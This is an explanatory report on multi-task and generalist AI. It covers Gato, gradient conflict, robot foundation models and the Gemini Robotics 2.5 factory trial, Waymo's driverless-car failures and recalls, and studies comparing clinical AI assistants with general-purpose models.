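DeepMind's Gato, which Reed, Zolna and colleagues presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early attempt to train one network on hundreds of tasks. It played video games, captioned pictures, chatted and moved a robot arm.

To make this possible, the researchers turned every task into the same kind of sequence. Pieces of text became whole numbers below 32,000, and pictures became patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For movements, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal steps and numbered these from 32,000 upwards. A joint command of 0.25 falls on step 640, so it became the number 32,640. A transformer with about 1.2 billion weights then learned to predict the next item by minimising

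−Σ mₜ · log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

where sₜ is the item at position t, and mₜ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learned what to do or write next, but not what its camera would show next.

Most of the control data came from specialised agents that were each already good at one task, and Gato learned to imitate them. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, it got at least halfway from random behaviour to the specialist's score. That breadth is impressive, but the threshold is low enough that Gato could meet it while performing much worse than the specialist.

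Gato had mixed results against narrower networks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so in 44. The Atari version was trained far more on those games, so the gap doesn't prove that training on other tasks lowered Gato's scores. When stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm, Gato succeeded 50.2% of the time, about the same as an earlier network built only for stacking (49.0%).

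### Helping and hindering

Joint training can help because tasks have parts in common. Suppose a developer has 100 demonstrations of each of ten kitchen tasks, all of which begin with finding a cup in the camera image. A single network would learn to find cups from all 1,000 demonstrations, while ten separate networks would each learn from only 100. The 1,000 demonstrations would also cover ten different settings, so a shortcut such as "the cup is next to the sink" would be less likely to work.

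Training a network on one task can also make it perform worse on another, an effect called negative transfer. The usual explanation is that the tasks need different changes to the same weights. Researchers can measure these differences during training from each task's gradient, which lists how fast the task's loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient.

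Take a network with two weights, and suppose that the gradients of its two tasks are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is

g₁ · g₂ = 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8

A negative dot product means that the tasks conflict. A small step of size η that follows only the second task lowers its loss by about η but raises the first task's loss by about 0.8η. If the developer adds the gradients, the sum is (0.2, 0.6), and a step along it lowers each loss by about 0.2η, a fifth of the reduction from training on that task alone.

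Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the part of each gradient that opposes the other. For the first task this gives

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) · g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)

The result is at right angles to g₂, so a small step along it leaves the second task's loss almost unchanged. The same correction turns g₂ into (0, 0.6). But the two corrected gradients add up to (0.36, 1.08), which is exactly 1.8 times the sum of the original gradients. Since the direction hasn't changed, the developer could have taken the same step by raising the learning rate.

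This happens whenever two gradients have the same length. If the second were three times as long, at (−2.4, 1.8), the plain sum would be (−1.4, 1.8), and following it would make the first task worse. Following the corrected sum, (0.36, 2.28), would improve both tasks. The developer could also get this step by multiplying the first task's loss by 3.4 and the second's by about 1.27, but the right multipliers would change during training.

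Later tests suggest that in practice, too, most of the improvement comes from careful tuning. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Kurin, De Palma and colleagues compared gradient corrections and related methods with adding up the losses. With the standard precautions that developers use for single tasks, the simple sum matched or beat the complicated methods on image tasks and simulated robot arms. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues similarly found in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) that a weighted sum with well-chosen weights did as well as the special methods.

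Larger networks also help. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2023) found in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* that languages interfered seriously with each other mainly when the network was very small for the amount of data. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) reports that, for simulated robot arms, enlarging a simple network worked better than using more elaborate designs with the same number of weights. These findings fit the two-weight example in the previous section, where spare capacity allowed a network to do both tasks perfectly.

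A larger network can't resolve a conflict between tasks that comes from missing context. The camera may show the same cup and sponge in two tasks, one requiring the robot to reach for the cup and the other for the sponge. A network of any size needs an instruction that specifies the task.

### Pooling data from many robots

The Open X-Embodiment Collaboration (2023), in *Robotic Learning Datasets and RT-X Models*, tested joint training on real robots. More than twenty institutions pooled over a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. The researchers trained networks on part of this collection and compared them with networks trained on one robot's data.

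Pooling data helped laboratories that had little of their own. A small network trained on the pooled data, RT-1-X, had an average success rate about 50% higher than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. But RT-1-X did worse on a Google robot that already had a large dataset. It completed 73% of familiar tasks, while a network of the same design trained only on that robot's data completed 92%. A much larger network, RT-2-X, reached 91% with pooled data. The small network seems to have lost some skill in joint training because it couldn't fit all the data, while the larger one avoided nearly all of that loss.

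The researchers also tested the large network on skills that the Google robot's own data lacked but another robot's data contained. The network completed 27.3% of these tasks when trained without the pooled data and 75.8% when trained with it. When the researchers left out the dataset containing the relevant skills, it completed 42.8%. So the Google robot did gain skills from another robot's data, but those skills were already in the network's training data.

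Toyota Research Institute made a more careful comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), using randomised trials in which the people running the robots didn't know which network was in control. One network learned many tasks, but it did not consistently beat networks trained from scratch on a single task. The researchers suspect this was partly because it did not reliably follow its language instructions. After fine-tuning on a given task, it did better than the single-task networks, and it could learn a new task with three to five times less data. The robot in the best-known trial of 2026 was also trained broadly first and then specialised.

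### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz trial

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Such a model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. It usually works with a second model, so the leading robots do not quite have one network for everything. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that many humanoid robots use one model to plan the job and another to turn each step into low-level commands. Google's robots have divided the work this way since at least two generations ago, when Google DeepMind (2025) described two models working together.

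Google DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 tasks. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than with the earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives figures for some of the tasks.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
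| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

A single model now does all of these tasks at least some of the time, but its success rate ranges from 100% to below 50%. The figures don't show whether joint training works better than single-task training, because the new model may also have differed from the old one in size, data and design. The zeros are also hard to interpret, because Google DeepMind had reported 32% on a dustpan task for Gemini Robotics 2 in July, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The November comparison must have used a different baseline, robot or version of the task.

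These were laboratory results, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The factory trial took place at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. The planning model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the robot's arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, and Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

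The 96% is a result for one narrow task in a real workplace that the robot had trained for. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved performance considerably and that it dropped only slightly on the real line, as 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. The small drop is good evidence that the skill carried over from the practice site to the factory, but it doesn't show how the robot would handle a part or a job it hadn't been trained for.

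Google DeepMind also did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or how fast the line ran. If the robot made 50 attempts, its true success rate could be between about 87% and 99%. With 1,000 attempts, the range would be 95% to 97%. If the 96% figure refers to single brackets rather than whole containers, and failures are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰).

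Training a robot model for a new place or machine has become easier. Google DeepMind (2026) said in July that a smaller model, designed to run on the robot itself, could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. For version 2.5, the company used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of practice runs in them. Adding the new conditions to the training data also worked for the concrete networks.

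### Language models in a simulated humanoid

Another approach is to have a general-purpose language model that can write code work out how to move the robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, making a chess move, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

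For each task, each model had five practice episodes, each in a new scene. From these it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, such as a different melody or shelf level. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

The average combines very different results across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on the piano, an abacus and a conveyor task that involved fitting a part onto a cart. It succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Every model tested walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

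Each model had already practised the same task five times, so only the scenes were new. The test therefore measures how well a model transfers a skill to another room, not how it handles a task it has never tried. This is more than the Mercedes trial tested, but it was done only in simulation.

The notes and code also avoid negative transfer. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and what it learns about the piano goes into files for the piano task, so learning to pour water can't damage that skill. However, the model has to work out its movements from written notes, which may be one reason it did so badly on the tasks that depend on delicate grasping.

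A score of this kind reflects both the language model and its control software. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several robot bodies and several ways to control them, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions.

Language models have nevertheless overtaken dedicated robot models on at least one broad ranking. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranked language models first and second in November. Playground counts a task as solved if the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. Across five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks solved rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% three months later. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved by that standard, but any judgement about what these systems can't do may be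 out of date within months.

### Walking while carrying

All the results so far are for tasks done one after another. A robot that can walk and can hold a box may still fall when it does both at once, because each action changes the conditions for the other. If a 35-kilogram robot holds a 2-kilogram box half a metre in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 2 × 0.5 / 37 metres, or 2.7 centimetres, which is a noticeable part of the length of its foot. If the training data contain only walking without a load and lifting while standing still, walking with a load is out of distribution, even though both skills are familiar.

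Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini Robotics 2, the July model, give some idea of the trade-off. humanoid.guide reports that on an Apollo robot using its whole body, the model picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%. To reach the floor, the robot has to bend or crouch and keep its balance while it controls its hand. The floor may also be harder for other reasons, such as a poorer view of the object. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the robots as still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

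Some researchers respond by dividing the body between two controllers. FALCON, a 2025 system by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, uses one for the legs and another for the arms and trains them together, so that each learns to adapt to the other. During training, the researchers applied gradually increasing forces to the robot's hands. The trained system carried loads, pulled carts and opened doors. Its arms followed their intended path about twice as accurately as those of the systems it was compared with, while the robot stayed stable. Training with these forces probably contributed to the gain in accuracy, so the gain can't be credited to the division alone.

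A robot also has to balance competing goals, such as finishing a job and not hitting anyone. Gemini Robotics 2.5 adjusts its movements during a task to avoid hazards. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Those are relative gains, so the rate near people could have risen from 30% to 43% or from 65% to 93%. A factory manager deciding whether staff can work beside the robot would need the final rate and a separate count of failures in which it touched someone.

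## Driverless taxis in blackouts, floods and roadworks

A factory robot can practise a job before it starts work, but a driverless taxi has to deal with whatever happens on a public road. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had covered 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo reports that its cars crash far less often than human drivers over the same distance. But since September 2025 its cars have passed stopped school buses, blocked streets during a blackout, driven into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo described most of these failures in recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In these recalls Waymo kept the cars and either updated their software or restricted where they drive.

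### How the car drives and when it asks for help

Each car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks that process the data. The sensor fusion encoder combines all three kinds of data over time and picks out the objects around the car. It has to work within a fraction of a second in case something appears from behind a parked car. The other network, a slower vision-language model, handles rare and complicated scenes. Waymo trained it using Google's general-purpose model Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data.

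A third network, the world decoder, takes the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. Other software then checks these paths for safety. The car does all this at once while balancing goals that can conflict, such as avoiding hazards and not holding up traffic.

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer intends it to drive itself. Waymo (2026) told California regulators in August that its cars' domain covered freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks, at every speed limit and in all rain and fog. It excluded only widespread snow or ice. Dark traffic lights and rows of cones can appear on any of these roads, so a passenger can't tell from the list how well the car handles them.

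When the software has low confidence in its interpretation of a scene, it can send a question to a remote worker, who sees the camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. In one example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), cones are arranged oddly and the worker confirms which lane is closed. Remote workers don't steer, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That ratio works only if the cars seldom need help and don't all need it at once. Outsiders can't check how often they need it, because Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose the figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

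### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But at some junctions the software also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer.

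For the first few hours this caused no notable trouble. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that from about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual volume and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at junctions with dark signals. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that had been in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes some ordinary waits in traffic, so it overstates how often cars got stuck because of a dark signal.

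A simple queue shows how quickly such a system can fall behind. Suppose that remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute. If 9 arrive each minute, the workers keep up and a car waits only briefly. If 20 arrive each minute, the number waiting after t minutes is

(20 − 10) · t

which comes to 300 after half an hour. A car that sends a request at that point waits another 30 minutes, since the workers need that long to answer the 300 ahead of it. Even if new requests then fall to 5 a minute, clearing the backlog takes an hour. These numbers are illustrative, and a real queue would behave a little differently. A waiting car sends no further requests, which slows the growth, but it may also block other cars and cause new ones.

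San Francisco's transport agency counted 42 separate incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

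The best explanation is that the cars had not faced an outage on this scale before. They could handle a dark signal, and Waymo's confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. The procedure dated from the company's early days, when there were fewer cars to send requests. The city objects to calling such events novel, because everyone knows that San Francisco will have more power cuts and earthquakes. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes during an emergency on five calls to the hotline without getting effective help.

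To fix the problem, Waymo changed the system rather than restricting where the cars drive. An alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. In the example, acting after five minutes would leave 50 cars waiting instead of 300. Waymo can also mark a whole district as blacked out. Without that context, a dark light might be a sensor misreading, but in a district without power the software should expect one. If marking the district halved requests to 10 a minute, the queue would not grow.

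### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to floodwater too deep to cross, on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected that the water might be too deep, and the car slowed down but kept going.

The software had detected the danger, so failure to recognise an unfamiliar scene can't be the main explanation. The fault was in how the car responded. The recall covers only faster roads, where a car might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. Competing goals seem the most likely cause, because a car that stops suddenly on a fast road risks being hit from behind, and most water on roads is shallow enough to drive through. This is an inference, as the recall report does not explain why the car kept going.

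On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In May it was still developing a permanent remedy. The restriction can work well for floods that follow heavy rain in known low spots, but it might not keep cars away from a flood caused by a burst water main, which would not appear in a weather forecast.

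### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix six times drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which may have acted separately or together: the software failed to recognise the works, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first is a problem of novelty, because the signs and cones were arranged too differently from those the software learned from. In the second, the car recognises the closure but enters it to avoid something else, so the fault is in how the software balances its goals. The Phoenix events look like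 the first kind, because Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. For the seven cars in May, the report leaves both possibilities open.

This time Waymo mainly relied on better software to fix the problem. The update helped cars recognise roadworks, gave roadworks higher priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might already be in a work zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway rides on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

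The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That same week, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back all lanes with a rolling roadblock. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

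From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesperson called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, and on 19 November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed lanes. At the end of the month it still had no permanent remedy, and it had replaced a software fix with limits on which roads its cars could use.

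It isn't clear whether the cars failed in the autumn for the same reasons as in May. If they did, the sequence resembles what happened to KataGo, which learned to defend against the attacks it had practised on and then lost to new variations. The failure at the traffic break is better explained by difficulty reading context. A patrol car driving slowly across the lanes might look like a slow vehicle to overtake, and a driver has to know what the officer is doing to understand that nobody may pass.

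### School buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo had long designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, so it sometimes treated a car that was correctly waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path.

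Competing goals are the best explanation, and a simplified planner shows how a change in prediction could upset the balance between them. Suppose that the planner gives a penalty of 10 for passing a stopped school bus, and a penalty for waiting of

20 × P(the car is blocking a priority vehicle)

If that probability is 0.1, the expected penalty for waiting is 2 and the car waits. If a new prediction method puts the probability at 0.6 in the same scene, the expected penalty for waiting is 12 and the car drives past the bus. The penalties themselves have not changed, and the new method may be more accurate on average. Waymo's remedy was a software update that stopped the goal of clearing the way from overriding the duty to wait. In the example, a penalty of more than 20 for passing the bus would have the same effect. All 3,067 affected cars had the update by 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12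 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

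Here the software had stopped the car and sent the right question to the person responsible for answering it, who got it wrong. Senator Markey's office argues that the case undermines the industry's assurance that cars will ignore dangerous advice. That criticism seems right, because a car that requests help when it can't interpret the scene has little basis for rejecting the answer. The office also asks whether a slow connection was to blame. This is less likely, since the car was standing still and Waymo gives a typical delay of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres.

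In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

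The update may have reduced the weekly number of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there had been ten incidents a week for eight weeks before the update and three a week for 30 school weeks after it, the totals would be 80 and 90, despite a 70% fall in the weekly number. But the update did not end the problem, and the query may show that the later incidents had other causes, as the one on 12 January apparently did.

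### An officer's hand signals

Waymo issued a second recall on 19 November 2026, over how its cars behave at junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped.

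This is a problem of context, because the fact that determined the right action was no longer in view. When a lorry hides the officer, the junction can look the same as one with no officer. A driver who has just been told to stop remembers the instruction and waits for a new one. The software must likewise retain the officer's signal and determine when it no longer applies, or the car might wait for ever. Waymo finished installing a software update to address this on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

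### A lower crash rate and repeated failures

Waymo's crash record is very good by its own figures. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) compares the company's cars, over more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025, with an average human driver covering the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on whether the measure was crashes that set off an airbag, injured anyone or caused serious injury. By September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

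These comparisons come from Waymo, so they are not independent. The human benchmark has to match the roads and conditions in which the cars drive, so a fleet that avoids snow and flooded roads should be compared with people who avoid them too. Even so, a moderately unfair benchmark would be unlikely to erase an advantage of more than 80%.

There is much less evidence on deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so 200 million miles of average human driving would produce only two or three deaths. Outside investigators have so far focused on individual incidents. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

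Like an average test score, an average crash rate can hide poor performance in rare scenes. Suppose that people have 4 crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 10 in unusual ones, while a driverless car has 0.8 and 100. If one mile in 10,000 is unusual, the overall rates per million miles are

People: 0.9999 × 4 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 4.00

Driverless car: 0.9999 × 0.8 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.81

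In a hypothetical example, a driverless car has 80% fewer crashes overall but is ten times as dangerous in unusual conditions. Waymo's crash rate in such conditions is unknown. People don't always handle these conditions well either, as the five other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin show.

Many of Waymo's failures also don't count as crashes, so crash statistics leave them out. The company reported no collisions in the school-bus recall or in the autumn incidents on closed freeway lanes, and a car that holds up an ambulance can do serious harm without hitting anything. San Francisco has asked for the number, length and location of the stops, but Waymo treats most of that information as confidential.

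A large fleet encounters rare situations regularly. In February 2026 Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a situation that occurs once in a million miles about four times a week, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 83 years. NHTSA used similar reasoning in October 2025, when the fleet drove about two million miles a week. After learning that one car had passed a school bus in Atlanta, it judged that there had probably been other such incidents.

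Waymo's cars also share software, so a fault in one is likely to be present in the rest. Seven cars could enter the same kind of closure on one day, and hundreds could send the same question in one evening. Human drivers' mistakes vary more because people differ in training and habits. But shared software also lets Waymo correct a fault in every car within days once it has found the cause and a remedy that works.

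## Specialised medical assistants compared with general-purpose models

Doctors can put questions about a patient to a general-purpose model such as GPT or to an assistant designed for clinicians. Two of the best-known assistants are UpToDate Expert AI, from Wolters Kluwer Health, and OpenEvidence, which Lazarus (2026) describes in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* as a free, ad-supported search engine for doctors. In June 2026 two studies compared such assistants with leading general-purpose models. The general-purpose models gave better answers in the first study, but OpenEvidence did in the second.

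### What retrieval adds to a language model

Both assistants combine a language model with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds the best ones to the model's input. The model then bases its answer on these passages and includes citations that the doctor can check. According to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*, both assistants draw only on clinical sources. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, list the New England Journal of Medicine and the Cochrane reviews among OpenEvidence's sources. OpenEvidence also has an agreement with the journal JAMA.

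The companies don't publish the details of their systems. A common way to search is to convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and rank the passages by

(q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is close to 1 when the question and the passage are about the same subject, but the passage may still not answer the question. If a doctor asks about the dose of a drug for a patient with kidney failure, a passage on the usual adult dose may score almost as high as the one the doctor needs.

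Retrieval helps most with facts that the model never learned, such as the results of a recent trial. It can also prevent invented references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications. They did not test whether the references supported the answers.

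But retrieval can also make an answer worse. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, note that this happens when the search finds the wrong material or the model makes poor use of it. Let r be the chance that the search finds the right passage, h the model's accuracy when it does, and w its accuracy when it doesn't. The overall accuracy is then

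rh + (1 − r)w

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly on its own, 97% with the right passage and 60% with a misleading one. Retrieval improves its accuracy only if the search finds the right passage more than 81% of the time. For a weaker model that answers 75% correctly on its own, with the other two figures unchanged, 41% is enough. So as general-purpose models improve, the search has to be more reliable to increase their accuracy.

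In both June studies, the general-purpose models could search the web. The studies therefore compared retrieval from selected medical sources with retrieval from the open web, along with everything else that differs between the products.

### The first study: general-purpose models ahead

The first study, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), used three tests. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations, and a panel of three language models graded the answers against its scoring guides. The third test used 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its internal version of GPT. Three physicians from a group of twelve graded each answer from 1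 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

The table shows MedQA and HealthBench scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The 95% intervals for the two clinical tools are from the 2025 preprint, and the other three use the same standard formula.

| System | MedQA, 500 questions | HealthBench, 500 questions (out of 100) | Clinical queries, 100 questions (1 to 4) |
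|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% (95.6% to 98.5%) | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% (91.8% to 95.9%) | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% (87.3% to 92.5%) | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% (86.6% to 92.0%) | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% (85.3% to 90.9%) | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Gemini clearly beat the clinical tools on the exam questions, but Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The clinical queries are better evidence, because they were never public and people graded the answers. The twelve graders often gave the same answer different scores, though usually within a point, and all of them ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary above its search results, scored 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools.

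OpenEvidence was weakest on clarity, averaging 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues also sorted the graders' notes on low-scoring answers. OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers and 12 of the 33 about answers that left out something important for safety, but only 4 of the 20 about factual errors. The notes were optional, so these counts are not error rates.

UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while the general-purpose models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%. The effect on UpToDate's average depends on how graders scored refusals. If each refusal counted as 1, its remaining answers would have averaged about 3.7, slightly better than Gemini's overall score. A doctor might prefer a tool that declines questions outside its sources, but an average score doesn't reflect that preference.

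### The second study: OpenEvidence ahead

In the second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June. Each physician received questions from their own specialty, each with two answers in the same layout that did not show their source. On each of five measures, the physician chose the better answer or rated the two equal. The general-purpose models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

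The main score is the win difference,

(wins − losses) / comparisons

which is 100% if a system always wins, −100% if it always loses, and zero if wins and losses balance. On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the rest about equal. The table shows each system's win difference against the other three, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

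| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | −2.1 (−9.5 to 5.3) | −1.5 (−9.3 to 6.3) | −21.1 (−29.1 to −13.3) |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 (21.5 to 37.4) | 3.5 (−7.0 to 14.1) | −13.7 (−23.9 to −3.5) | −19.4 (−30.8 to −8.5) |
| Source quality | 38.8 (31.7 to 45.8) | −2.7 (−12.1 to 6.4) | −14.1 (−23.7 to −4.6) | −22.1 (−32.4 to −12.1) |
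| Verifiability | 26.2 (19.5 to 32.8) | 0.5 (−7.3 to 8.1) | −8.6 (−16.6 to −0.6) | −18.0 (−26.4 to −9.7) |
| Completeness | 30.9 (23.0 to 38.6) | 3.1 (−7.0 to 12.9) | −3.8 (−13.3 to 5.7) | −30.2 (−39.6 to −20.7) |

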